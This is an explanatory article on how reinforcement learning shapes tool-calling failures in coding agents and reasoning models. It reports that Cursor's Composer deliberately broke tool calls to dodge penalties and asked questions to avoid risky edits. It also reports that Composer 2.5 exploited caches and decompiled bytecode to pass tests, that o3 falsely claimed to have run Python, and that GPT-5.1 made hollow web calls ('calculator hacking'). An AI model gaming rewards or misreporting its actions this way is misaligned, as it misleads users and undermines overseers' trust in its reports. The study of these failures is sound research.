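Cursor trains Composer first in simulated coding environments and then on its users' real sessions, a method it calls real-time RL. Jackson and colleagues explain that a user's computer is far easier to simulate than the user. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, adds that a model can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and behaves differently in it.

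One cycle of live training has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version and turns the users' responses into rewards.
2. It uses the rewards to update the model's weights.
3. It tests the new version for regressions, partly on its own benchmark, CursorBench.
4. If the results are good, it gives the new version to users.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day, each trained on data from nearly the same model. Cassano says the rewards come from signs that a user was happy or unhappy with an output. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues do not say how many users took part.

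Live training also yields less information per task, because a live request produces only one rollout. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which ran the model for Cursor during training, says in the same interview that training in simulation can run one task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, as GRPO does.

### Broken calls on hard tasks

According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer found that if it "deliberately emitted a broken tool call" on a task it would probably fail, it never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the training data as negative examples.

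Cursor has not published its reward values, but an example with assumed ones shows the incentive. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. If the chance of success is p, an honest attempt is worth on average

p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

| Chance of success | Honest attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
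| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |

While Cursor discarded broken calls, breaking a call gave a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on any task with less than a 50% chance of success. Once a broken call received a reward of −1, an honest attempt was better whenever it had any chance of success.

Training calculates no update from a discarded sample, unlike a sample with a reward of zero, so nothing directly strengthens the broken call. The broken call becomes more likely because training lowers the probability of the alternatives, and the probabilities must add up to one.

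Suppose the model either makes an honest attempt or, with probability b, breaks the call. Let z be the model's raw score for breaking the call, before it converts its scores into probabilities. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the average change in z is proportional to

−b × (1 − b) × (2p − 1).

At a 20% chance of success, this equals 0.6 × b × (1 − b), which is positive. If the model breaks 1% of its calls, the push is about 0.006. If it breaks 20%, the push is about 0.096, or 16 times as strong, so broken calls that start as rare accidents can become more common slowly at first and then quickly. The example exaggerates the effect, because in a real model some of the probability taken from failed attempts goes to better attempts.

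This process needs some accidental broken calls at the start, but it doesn't require Composer to plan to avoid the penalty. Cursor says Composer broke the calls "deliberately", but Jackson and colleagues publish no reasoning in which Composer considers the penalty. They also don't report the rate of broken calls before or after the fix, so the size of the problem is unknown.

The outcome also depends on the baseline, the average reward that training usually subtracts from each reward. When a model attempts the same task many times, the baseline can be the average over the attempts that were not discarded. The positive and negative updates then cancel out, so broken calls become no more likely on average. A live request has no other attempts to compare with, so Cursor may have used an average over all tasks instead. If it did, attempts at hard tasks would mostly fall below the baseline and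 attempts at easy tasks above it. Broken calls would then become more common on hard tasks and rarer on easy ones, which matches Cursor's description. Cursor has not said which baseline it used.

Discarding samples with broken calls can also make a worsening model look better. Suppose success earns +1 and failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success on half of all tasks and an 80% chance on the other half. If it attempts every task, its average reward is 0. If it breaks its calls on all the hard tasks, the remaining samples average +0.6, but users get no help with half their tasks.

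Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training because real users notice when the model fails them. But here Cursor was discarding the samples that would have contained those users' complaints.

A similar problem can arise when a training method leaves rollouts that exceed a length limit out of the update. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites a study in which this made outputs grow too long too quickly. One plausible reason is that an overlong rollout avoids a failing score, just as a broken call did. In small-scale tests, Cursor saw no benefit from leaving such rollouts out, so it kept them in.

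### Questions in place of edits

In the second failure, which involved no invalid calls, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues say a quirk in the reward function kept this incentive from ever reversing. Without intervention, the share of responses with an edit would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the edit rate.

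The same arithmetic applies if a question earns 0 and an edit with a 20% chance of success is worth −0.6 on average. But Cursor cannot penalise every question as it can every broken call, because a question is sometimes the right response, and the penalty would push Composer towards editing when the request is unclear. Cursor therefore has to balance two errors, and its later test suite covers both. One test measures how the model handles ambiguous requests, and another checks whether it edits code when the user only asked a question.

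### The short-term reward explanation

Composer's two failures fit a broader explanation of bad tool calls. In full, it has four steps:

1. Training scores a result that it can measure soon, such as passing tests or a user keeping an edit.
2. Some bad calls raise this score or leave it unchanged, and their costs fall elsewhere. They may waste time, leave code that is hard to maintain, or mislead the user.
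3. Training strengthens whatever came before a high score, so the bad calls survive or spread.
4. More training of this kind strengthens the habit, so a newer model can call tools worse than an older one.

Researchers have proposed parts of this explanation for reasoning models. *rStar2-Agent* (2025), a technical report on a model that reasons with coding tools, states the third step most clearly. It argues that a reward for the final answer cannot penalise faulty tool calls, so a model that makes them and still answers correctly learns that such errors are acceptable. *Better Models* applies the same argument to calls that a harness repairs.

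Users reported that o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, described actions it could not have taken. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has offered two explanations. In a set of slides, *The art of the model*, he suspects "too much reinforcement learning training on long tool use chains". He also endorsed the theory that the cause was "softer verification functions", in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. A soft check might reward a call that only looks like work. Both explanations fit Lambert's account of over-optimisation in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, in which the training process is stronger than the environment or reward it learns from and finds their flaws.

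Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has criticised reinforcement learning more generally. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he thinks it is terrible but everything else is much worse. The Decoder reports that he has called reward functions "super sus" because they are unreliable and easy to game. Sonya Huang, the host of the Sequoia interview, asked Cassano about another of Karpathy's objections, that a long rollout yields only a little information at its end. Cassano declined to say whether Cursor had found a way to get more information from each rollout.

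These critics mostly object that the reward fails to measure something or carries too little information. None of them says that a reward comes too soon, and Lambert's concern about long chains of calls suggests that it comes too late.

### A short horizon or a wrong measure

A reward described as "short-term" can have either of two faults. Its horizon may be too short, meaning that it measures the right thing but stops before some of the bad effects appear. Or it may measure the wrong thing, in which case the bad incentive would remain however long the developers waited.

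Reinforcement learning has a standard way to express a horizon. The value of a step is the sum of the later rewards, with each further step reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a penalty 20 steps later counts for only 0.9²⁰, or about 12% of its size, so a model would have less reason to avoid a careless call whose consequences come late. GRPO with an outcome reward does not discount later penalties, because every token in the rollout shares the same advantage. In Composer 2's simulated training, when a task outgrows the model's context window, the model writes a summary and continues from it. Cursor applies the final reward to every token in this chain, including the summaries. The reward is therefore not short-term within a rollout, and if the horizon is too short, the neglected consequences must arise after the rollout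 ends.

The two faults lead to different predictions:

| Test | Horizon too short | Wrong measure |
|---|---|---|
| Score the same thing later | Fewer bad calls | Little change |
| Change what the score counts, at the same time | Little change | Fewer bad calls |
| Train on tasks with only one step | No such bad calls | Bad calls can still appear |
| Train on longer tasks with the same score | Fewer bad calls | No improvement, and more flaws to exploit |

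Composer's broken calls support the explanation that Cursor was measuring the wrong thing. Cursor's software could detect an invalid call as soon as the model wrote it, and waiting a week for the user's feedback would not have helped if Cursor then discarded the sample. Cursor's fix changed what counted without changing the timing.

The cause of the clarifying questions is less clear. If Cursor scored each response separately, Composer could ask a question to delay a risky edit until after scoring. The fault would then be in the scoring horizon, and scoring the whole session might have removed the incentive. But if an unfinished task still carried no penalty, Composer could have kept asking questions until the user gave up. Cursor's remark that the incentive never reverses suggests a flaw in the measure, but the post does not describe the reward function in enough detail to be sure.

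Research on a smaller model also suggests that the way reward is measured can cause tool-calling failures. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a small Qwen model to write tool calls as JSON and scored the output itself. When penalties for errors were mild, the model added surplus calls, which still earned a little reward, and filled in arbitrary values when it was uncertain. Giving zero reward for any error worked better. The surplus calls had no delayed effects that the reward failed to count. The paper gives no error rates for these early trials.

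*MENTOR* (2025), which presents a method for teaching small models to use tools, provides a more direct comparison by training the same system with different combinations of rewards. Invalid calls quickly fell to nearly zero when the reward included a term for valid calls, but the error rate remained unstable without that term. This is what one would expect if the original reward had measured the wrong thing.

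Final rewards do teach models to correct some bad calls, however. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) took 191 rollouts that contained a failed call and had two versions of a model choose the next action. The version trained with reinforcement learning corrected the call 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the base model. With 191 trials each, a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

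This result narrows the third step of the explanation. A final reward directly reinforces recovery, because a rollout can still succeed after the model recovers from an error, but it gives the model little reason to avoid errors it can repair. A model trained this way may therefore become good at repairing its calls while still making many of the same mistakes.

Nobody has yet published a comparable test of the horizon for coding agents. Cursor could run one by training two copies of Composer on the same sessions, one scored on whether an edit survives for an hour and the other on whether it survives for a month. Users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but a change that seems fine then can cause trouble later. Jackson and colleagues expect the feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result. Cassano says Cursor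 has been shortening its update cycle to make training stable, and will have to lengthen it again as tasks get longer.

### Penalties and stricter checks in Composer 2

Cursor's later training rewards Composer for how it works as well as for the result. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes penalties for poor tool calls, such as creating a to-do list and leaving its items unfinished. Cursor also watches for new habits during training and sometimes adds a reward to counter them. For example, the model began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal.

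Cursor checks tool arguments more strictly in some training environments than in its product, to make the model's calls more precise. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic does the reverse.

Composer 2 also pays a penalty for effort. Cursor combines the number of tool calls, turns and various kinds of tokens into one quantity x and subtracts

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where k and q determine the curve. A failed call and its retry therefore cost something even if the task succeeds. But the curve flattens as x grows, because Cursor wants the model to be quick on easy tasks and to take its time on hard ones. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, which are assumed values, raising x from 0 to 1 costs 0.83, while raising it from 100 to 101 costs 0.10. The penalty is therefore weakest in long rollouts, which offer the most opportunities for wasted calls.

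### Feedback on a single turn

Long rollouts also make it harder to tell which call deserves blame. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that calls a tool it does not have, receives the message "Tool not found" and carries on. In a rollout with hundreds of calls, that one mistake hardly affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, which it released in May 2026, Cursor therefore added feedback aimed at the faulty turn:

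1. Cursor selects the turn in which the model could have done better.
2. It inserts a short hint into the context at that point, such as a reminder with the list of available tools.
3. The model with the hint serves as the teacher. It gives the nonexistent tool a lower probability and a valid replacement a higher one.
4. The model without the hint serves as the student. Training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's for that turn only.

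In the shopping-cart example, the student might give `replace_line` a probability of 30% and `edit` 60%. After reading the list of tools, the teacher might give them 2% and 95%. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, so the student becomes more likely to choose `edit` even without the reminder. The student still learns from the final reward for the rest of the rollout.

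This method addresses credit assignment rather than the horizon. It should work best when the model can make the right call but overlooks something it needs to know. This was often true of the agents in StateMirror, since they usually corrected a hallucinated call after a precise warning. The method can't teach a correction that the model fails to make even with the hint. Cursor also has to detect the mistake first, which is easy when the model calls a missing tool but hard when it makes a plausible edit to the wrong function. Cursor doesn't report error rates with and without the method, so its effect on tool calls remains unmeasured.

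Composer 2.5 continued to find flaws in its rewards. Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. For one type of task, Cursor deleted a feature from a working program and asked the model to rebuild it, using the program's tests as the reward. In one case, the model found a leftover type-checking cache, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an external API. Cursor found these shortcuts by using other agents to monitor the training.

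## Collapse of tool-call format during reinforcement learning

Composer broke calls because it got a higher reward for a broken call than for failing a hard task. Reinforcement learning can destroy a model's call format even when broken calls earn no reward. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with GRPO alone, and by the end both had almost stopped completing tasks. They attribute the collapse to a few formatting tokens that the models began to put in the wrong places. A developer would probably catch a failure this severe in testing, but might miss a milder one.

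### The training runs

The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, the latter with its reasoning switched off. The tasks came from the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), in which a user makes several requests and the model fulfils them with tools, for example by booking a flight. The models trained on 300 tasks and were tested on others. A rollout earned a reward of 1 if it left the simulated systems in the right state and made the necessary calls, and 0 otherwise.

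Over 300 steps of GRPO training, the share of test tasks that Qwen2.5 completed fell from 3.5% to 0%, and Qwen3's share fell from 12.5% to 1.5%. Qwen2.5's reward dropped abruptly during training, while its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model jumped and stayed high. Qwen3's training curve changed less abruptly, with small gains that could fade.

Such a low starting rate gives GRPO little to learn from. If every attempt has a 3.5% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability 0.965⁸, or about 75%, and the model learns nothing from that group. The share of such groups is higher if some tasks are much harder than others.

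This also explains why the model did not recover. Once it writes only broken calls, every group fails and every advantage is zero, so the reward cannot restore the format. A penalty for drifting from the original model could restore it, but its weight here was only 0.0001.

### How one token spoils a sound call

Qwen's call format relies on control tokens, which mark the structure of the output. One opens a tool call, one closes it, and another ends the model's turn. Hao and colleagues sorted the models' outputs into four types, shown here with the shopping-cart example:

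| Type | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Healthy call | Opening marker, the full `edit` call, closing marker, end of turn |
| Healthy response | "The total now includes the quantity", end of turn |
| Polluted text | "The total now includes", opening marker, end of turn |
| Collapsed | Opening marker, end of turn |

Suppose the model writes the opening marker and then this:

```json
{"name": "edit", "arguments": {"path": "src/cart.py", "old_text": "total += price", "new_text": "total += price * quantity"}}
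```

The tool, the path and both strings are right. But if the model now ends its turn without the closing marker, a strict parser misses the call and the agent may stop early. If the end-of-turn token comes directly after the opening marker, the model never writes the call.

A small rise in that token's probability is enough to make many calls fail, because the model could pick it at any step. If the token has a 2% chance at each step of a 60-token call, the model completes the call only about 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰).

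Early in training, Qwen2.5 kept tool calls separate from ordinary text. Fragments of call markup then began to appear in its ordinary replies, and eventually most outputs were an opening marker followed by the end of the turn. Hao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had strengthened the control tokens too much.

Their counts show the order of events but not the cause. They could have tested the cause by leaving the control tokens out of the updates and checking whether the collapse still happened. They suggest that the model cuts the interaction short to gain reward or avoid a penalty, but their reward function gave an empty reply 0, the same score as a genuine attempt that failed.

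Other researchers attribute similar collapses to different causes. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) attributes collapse to an effect it calls lazy likelihood displacement. According to the summary in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), successful and failed rollouts share many tool-use actions, so lowering the probability of the failures also suppresses correct behaviour. This could apply to control tokens, which appear in both good and bad calls. Other possible causes include mismatches between the software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the model, which Arctic-SWE's developers also had to fix. Hao and colleagues did not test these explanations.

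### Evidence that the ability survives

To find out whether the collapsed model could still use tools, the researchers tested Qwen2.5 on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, with prompts that asked for calls in one of two formats. The GRPO model scored 0% in Qwen's own format, which they had used in training. The same model scored 24.75% in ACEBench's format, close to the original model's 26%.

This is good evidence that the collapse did not erase the model's knowledge of tools, but it covers only simple tasks. On ACEBench's multi-turn tasks, every version of the model, including the original, scored 0% in the unfamiliar format, so the test cannot show whether multi-step ability survived. The collapsed model also did no better than the original, which means it kept an old ability but learned nothing useful.

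A more direct test would use constrained decoding, with the server blocking the end-of-turn token until the model had completed its call. This could show whether the collapsed model still chose the right tool and arguments in its own format.

### Supervisory signals compared

Hao and colleagues then tried to prevent the collapse by adding examples or hints to the training:

- **Supervised training first.** The model imitates correct rollouts before reinforcement learning begins.
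- **Off-policy guidance.** A correct rollout from the dataset replaces one of the eight in each group.
- **Hints.** The model writes two of the eight rollouts with a hint in the prompt, and training then removes the hint.
- **Supervision from errors.** When all attempts at a task fail, the model trains on the correct solution. These supervised rounds alternate with reinforcement learning.
- **Reflection.** This also alternates, and adds written analyses of the model's rollouts by GPT-5 mini.

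The table gives the percentage of tasks completed at the end of training. The ACEBench columns are for Qwen2.5.

| Training | BFCL, Qwen2.5 | BFCL, Qwen3 | ACEBench, Qwen's format | ACEBench, its own format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO alone | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 24.75 |
| Supervised alone | 16.75 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
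| Off-policy guidance | 1.5 | 0.0 | 23.2 | 25.75 |
| Hints | 0.0 | 0.75 | 0.0 | 22.5 |
| Supervision from errors | 20.0 | 23.25 | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| Reflection | 25.75 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

Of the methods that used reinforcement learning, only the two alternating ones beat the original on BFCL for both models. Much of their gain probably comes from the supervised part, since supervised training alone reached 16.75% and 20%. Supervision from errors added 3.25 points for each model. Reflection added 9 points for Qwen2.5 but lowered the score by half a point for Qwen3.

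Off-policy guidance failed even though every group contained a correct answer. If all seven of the model's own attempts fail, the inserted rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. Training pushes the model hard towards text that it would rarely have written itself. The researchers saw much larger shifts in the model's probabilities with this method than with ordinary GRPO, and suspect that these shifts destabilised training. They also suggest that imitation needs larger updates than reinforcement learning, which is difficult when both share one update.

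Qwen3's collapse after supervised training may have a simpler cause, a mismatch between the supervised examples and the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Only the prompts contained an empty reasoning block, which was added to switch off the model's reasoning. Hao and colleagues attribute most of the damage to this mismatch.

This protection can also make a model worse at using other formats. Supervised training fitted Qwen2.5 so closely to one tool-call format that it scored 0% in ACEBench's format. The alternating methods reduced this problem but did not eliminate it, so a developer who uses them to stabilise training may get a model that does worse in an unfamiliar harness.

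### Scoring each part of a call

Partial credit could also help, because it gives the model something to learn from when no attempt succeeds. An influential early version is *ToolRL*, in which Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, score the format, the tool's name, the argument names and the argument values separately. The format earns 0 or 1. The other scores add up to a match score R, which they compare with its maximum S:

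correctness = 6 × R / S − 3.

For the shopping-cart edit, S is 5, with one point for the tool's name, one for the set of argument names, and one for each of the three values.

| Call | Name | Argument names | Values | Total reward, with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Adds `requireUnique` | 1 | 0.75 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Wrong path | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 |

The invented key lowers the reward by only 0.3, but GRPO can magnify this penalty. If three calls in a group of four are correct and the fourth adds the key, GRPO divides by the group's small standard deviation, which gives the flawed call an advantage of about −1.73. This reward would therefore discourage an error like the one in Pi.

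Qian and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-1.5B model with GRPO, without supervised training first and without any penalty for drift. It did not collapse, and its overall BFCL score rose from 19.4% to 46.2%. They used single steps, whereas Hao and colleagues scored whole conversations, so comparing the two studies cannot isolate the effect of the reward. Still, the result shows that this model can avoid collapse during GRPO without supervised examples.

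Replacing the separate scores with a single all-or-nothing match lowered the same model's result to 36.7%. Most of the loss came from cases where no tool was suitable. The model recognised 56% of these with separate scores and 12% with the single match, while its accuracy on simple calls hardly changed. Giving format as much weight as correctness also lowered the result, to 39.5%.

Computing the separate scores requires a known correct call for every step. A coding agent can often read several files in any order or fix a bug in several ways, so this reward would penalise a good call that differs from the reference. The reward also did little for longer tasks, and the 1.5B model still completed only 2.25% of BFCL's multi-turn tasks.

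### Rubrics, final states and bonuses for calls

A rubric allows more than one route to the answer. Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge each rollout against a list of requirements. The reward was the share of essential requirements met. The share of benchmark tasks on which Qwen2.5-14B met at least three quarters of the requirements rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. They argue that rewarding only complete success would have left most rollouts without a useful signal, but they do not report a run with that reward.

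The judge can make mistakes, and assigning credit to individual steps can make them more harmful. In *CM2* (2026), Zhang, Song and colleagues trained an 8B model with checklists that a language model scored. When they assigned credit to each step, the model improved fastest at first, but training then collapsed earlier and more severely than when each rollout received one score. They think GRPO amplifies the judge's random errors, so they combine many criteria into one reward per rollout. The model trained this way completed 36.5% of BFCL's multi-turn tasks, against 26.75% after supervised training on the same data.

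A reward based on the final state needs no judge for most tasks. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built ThinkingBox, a simulated workplace in which the agent changes bookings, refunds and similar records. If cᵢ is 1 when check i passes and 0 when it fails, the reward is

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ.

The reward is zero if any check fails, including a check for changes the agent should not have made. GRPO with this reward raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 51.7% to 60.8%.

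*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) gives an example of a valid but wrong tool call. Company policy required a manager's approval for a hotel change, but before training the model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After training, it left the booking unchanged in all 20. The model succeeded in all 20 attempts at 38 of the 507 tasks before training and 107 afterwards, although the paper's figure for the untrained model implies about 55 rather than 38.

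This reward is as strict as the one under which Hao and colleagues' models collapsed. The 27B model already succeeded in half its attempts, so its groups more often contained both successes and failures. But a low starting success rate does not always cause a collapse. In the same environment, a 9B model improved from 5.7% to 13.3% with training that changed only a small set of added weights.

Coding agents can receive partial credit based on the number of tests they pass. *T1* (2026) rewards a terminal agent for each test assertion it satisfies, and reports that the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. This reward lets the agent learn from a partial fix, but it also gives credit for work that a user could not use.

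Some researchers reward the tool calls themselves, which carries the clearest risk that the model will make calls only to earn the reward. The reward in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes 0.1 per tool call, with a cap to prevent "tool abuse". *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) gives its bonus only once for each distinct successful call, and never for calls that only read data. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) notes that rewarding a model for covering the expected calls encourages extra calls, since they can raise the match but never lower it.

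### Collapse and released models

A developer would notice a complete collapse quickly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of training failures, lists warning signs such as near-identical outputs and a sudden jump in divergence from the original model. It also describes late collapses after about 80 stable steps, and recommends stopping early when outputs become too similar. Hao and colleagues tested the final version of each model, but some models had performed well earlier in training. A company would normally release one of those earlier versions.

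Polluted text is a more plausible source of errors in released models. A developer could miss a marker that the model misplaces once in a thousand calls, or only in long sessions. Tests in a single format could also miss a serious fault, as Qwen2.5's results on ACEBench show. Claude Code searches Claude's visible text for stray markers and asks the model to try again if it finds any. This check hints that the error occurs in released models, since Anthropic would otherwise have little reason to include it, but it does not show that reinforcement learning caused the error.

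The invented keys in Pi are a different fault, because those calls had intact markers and only their arguments broke the schema. Misplaced control tokens also do not explain calls to nonexistent tools, which can be well formed. Hao and colleagues' models were far smaller than any current coding model, and larger models seem to keep their format better, as the 9B model did in the Arctic-SWE experiments. Developers could check for the milder fault by counting misplaced control tokens in each saved version of a model, in several harnesses and in long sessions.

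## False reports of tool use in OpenAI's reasoning models

In April 2025, the nonprofit AI research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for running code. The models that collapsed in the experiments of Hao and colleagues could no longer write a complete call. o3 had the opposite problem, since it wrote fluent accounts of calls that did not exist. OpenAI's later reasoning models have misreported their tool use in other ways too:

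| Fault | What the record of calls contains | What the model tells the user | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call never made | No call | It ran a tool and got a result | o3 |
| Call made for show | A valid call that did not do the work | It did the work, such as a web search | GPT-5.1 |
| Call disowned | A valid call to one tool | It requested a different tool | GPT-5.5, in one unconfirmed report |

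A harness could catch the first and third faults by comparing the model's message with the calls the harness executed. A simple version of this check would miss a call made for show, because the record does contain a call, so someone has to read what the call did.

### Code that o3 never ran

Transluce's report, *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, drew on more than a thousand conversations, with prompts written either by people or by AI agents instructed to draw out false reports of tool use. In one conversation, a user asked for a prime number. The model gave a number that was not prime and described testing it in Python. When the user pointed out the error, the model blamed a mistake in copying the number from a terminal window. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on its own laptop.

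Two older reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, made similar claims. Many of the prompts were meant to provoke false claims, so the conversations cannot be used to estimate how often o3 made them in ordinary use.

Transluce proposed several explanations, including outcome reward. If training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for admitting ignorance, a guess with a 10% chance of being right receives 0.1 on average. This explains why a model would guess a prime number, but not why it would falsely claim to have used Python, since the claim does not make the number more likely to be prime. The claim raises the reward only if it persuades the grader.

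Another explanation is that the models had tools in training that they lacked in the test. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, these models use tools such as Python and web browsing within their chains of thought. A model that has often written "I ran this in Python" after doing so may write the same sentence when Python is switched off. Running the same prompts with and without Python would test this explanation, which predicts fewer false claims when Python is available.

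The last explanation is that OpenAI's models discarded their reasoning between turns. When a user asked how o3 had found its answer, the model could no longer see the reasoning that had produced it, so it had to reconstruct an explanation from the visible conversation, which already contained the claim about Python. This could account for elaborate excuses such as the copying mistake, but not for the original claim, which o3 made while its reasoning was still available. Tests of serving software have since measured how discarded reasoning affects tool calls.

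Lambert suspects, in Interconnects, that training sometimes rewarded fake tool calls. That would explain the original claim more directly, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

### Training GPT-5 to admit failure

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) confirms that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or said it had completed tasks when it had not. It gives a general explanation that fits the false reports about Python, which is that a model can learn to trick fallible graders during reinforcement learning because succeeding earns a high reward.

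To counter this, OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting it could not finish them. Some were coding tasks that required a network connection or hardware the agent did not have. In others, OpenAI disabled the tools or made them return error codes. Others were missing something essential, such as the image a question was about.

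If a grader gives a fabricated result a reward of 1 when it accepts it and 0 when it rejects it, the expected reward for fabrication equals the probability of acceptance, q. Fabrication then earns more on average than an honest admission only when q is greater than the reward for honesty, h. If h is 0, any chance of acceptance favors fabrication. If the grader accepts 20% of fabrications, any h above 0.2 favors honesty. But if h is too high on ordinary tasks, the model may give up on work it could have done.

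OpenAI then compared the new model with o3. The first three rows show the share of test responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive. The last row shows the share of responses that a monitor flagged in conversations representative of real use.

| Setting | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
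| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Representative conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 56% |

The first three tests closely resemble the settings in which OpenAI trained the model to be honest, so they probably overstate how well the training transfers. The smaller reduction in representative conversations is consistent with that. But those conversations also contain other kinds of deception, and the monitor's mistakes make any true improvement harder to detect. On an internal test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. The 81% figure depends on how common deception is in the sample, so it may differ in real traffic.

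The training shows that a different reward can make false reports much rarer. It does not show what caused o3's claims, because rewarding honest admissions could suppress false reports whether they came from outcome reward or from a mismatch between training and testing. The remaining 17% in coding is high for anyone who relies on an agent's summary of its work, although every task in that test contained an obstacle that the agent could not overcome, unlike most everyday tasks.

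### GPT-5.1's calculator hacking

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, made a subtler kind of false report, using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* calls this "calculator hacking" and classifies it as a new form of reward hacking. OpenAI has attributed it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool.

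Suppose a user asks a question that the model can answer from memory. The model sends the browser tool a sum such as 2 + 2, gets the correct result, and then answers the question as though it had looked it up. The tool exists, its arguments fit the schema, and the call runs without an error. The answer may also be correct. Schema checks, constrained decoding and checks of workspace files would all let the call through.

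The reward criterion is at fault. If training rewards the use of a web tool, the model can get the same reward for using it to do a trivial sum as for a useful search. The sum is also easier, since the model does not have to choose search terms, read pages or reconcile sources that disagree.

Even a very small payment can have a large effect. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in all four attempts, and one attempt also contains a pointless web call that earns a bonus of 0.01. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1.01. Their mean is 1.0025 and their standard deviation is about 0.0043, so GRPO gives the attempt with the call an advantage of

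(1.01 − 1.0025) / 0.0043 ≈ +1.73,

and each of the others about −0.58. These are the same advantages as when one attempt in four succeeds and the others fail. The size of the bonus makes no difference, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. On questions that the model always answers correctly, the bonus is the only thing that distinguishes one attempt from another, so training teaches the model to make the call. OpenAI has not published the reward or said whether it uses GRPO. Without the division, the advantage would be only +0.0075, and the push would be much weaker.

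Calculator hacking is a stronger example of a reward fault than the repaired calls in Arctic-SWE because, according to OpenAI, training rewarded the bad behaviour rather than just failing to penalise it. A longer reward horizon would not have helped, so the problem was again what the reward measured rather than how short-term it was.

Removing the bonus would end the incentive, but developers often have good reason to encourage searches, because a model's answers from memory may be out of date. A safer approach would be to reward the model only when its final answer uses information the search returned. This is harder to score than the number of calls, and a model might then learn to cite pages it did not need.

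### Finding it by simulating deployment

Williams and colleagues investigated whether OpenAI could have found this behaviour before releasing GPT-5.1. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next response. An automated audit searched these responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model counted how often each known kind occurred.

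Williams and colleagues applied the audit to GPT-5.1 in hindsight and concluded that it would have found calculator hacking before release. They regard this as limited evidence, because it concerns a single behaviour that was relatively common. The audit can detect rarer behaviours when the sample is larger. For GPT-5.4 they audited about 700,000 conversations, enough for a behaviour that occurs in 3 of every 100,000 responses to appear about 20 times. They assume that the audit catches any behaviour that appears at least ten times, and it found no new kind of misbehaviour in this sample.

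The table shows how often known kinds of failure occurred after GPT-5.1 in the same study, in cases per 100,000 responses in real ChatGPT use. It also gives the forecast for GPT-5.4, which the researchers finalized after the model's release but before they looked at the results.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
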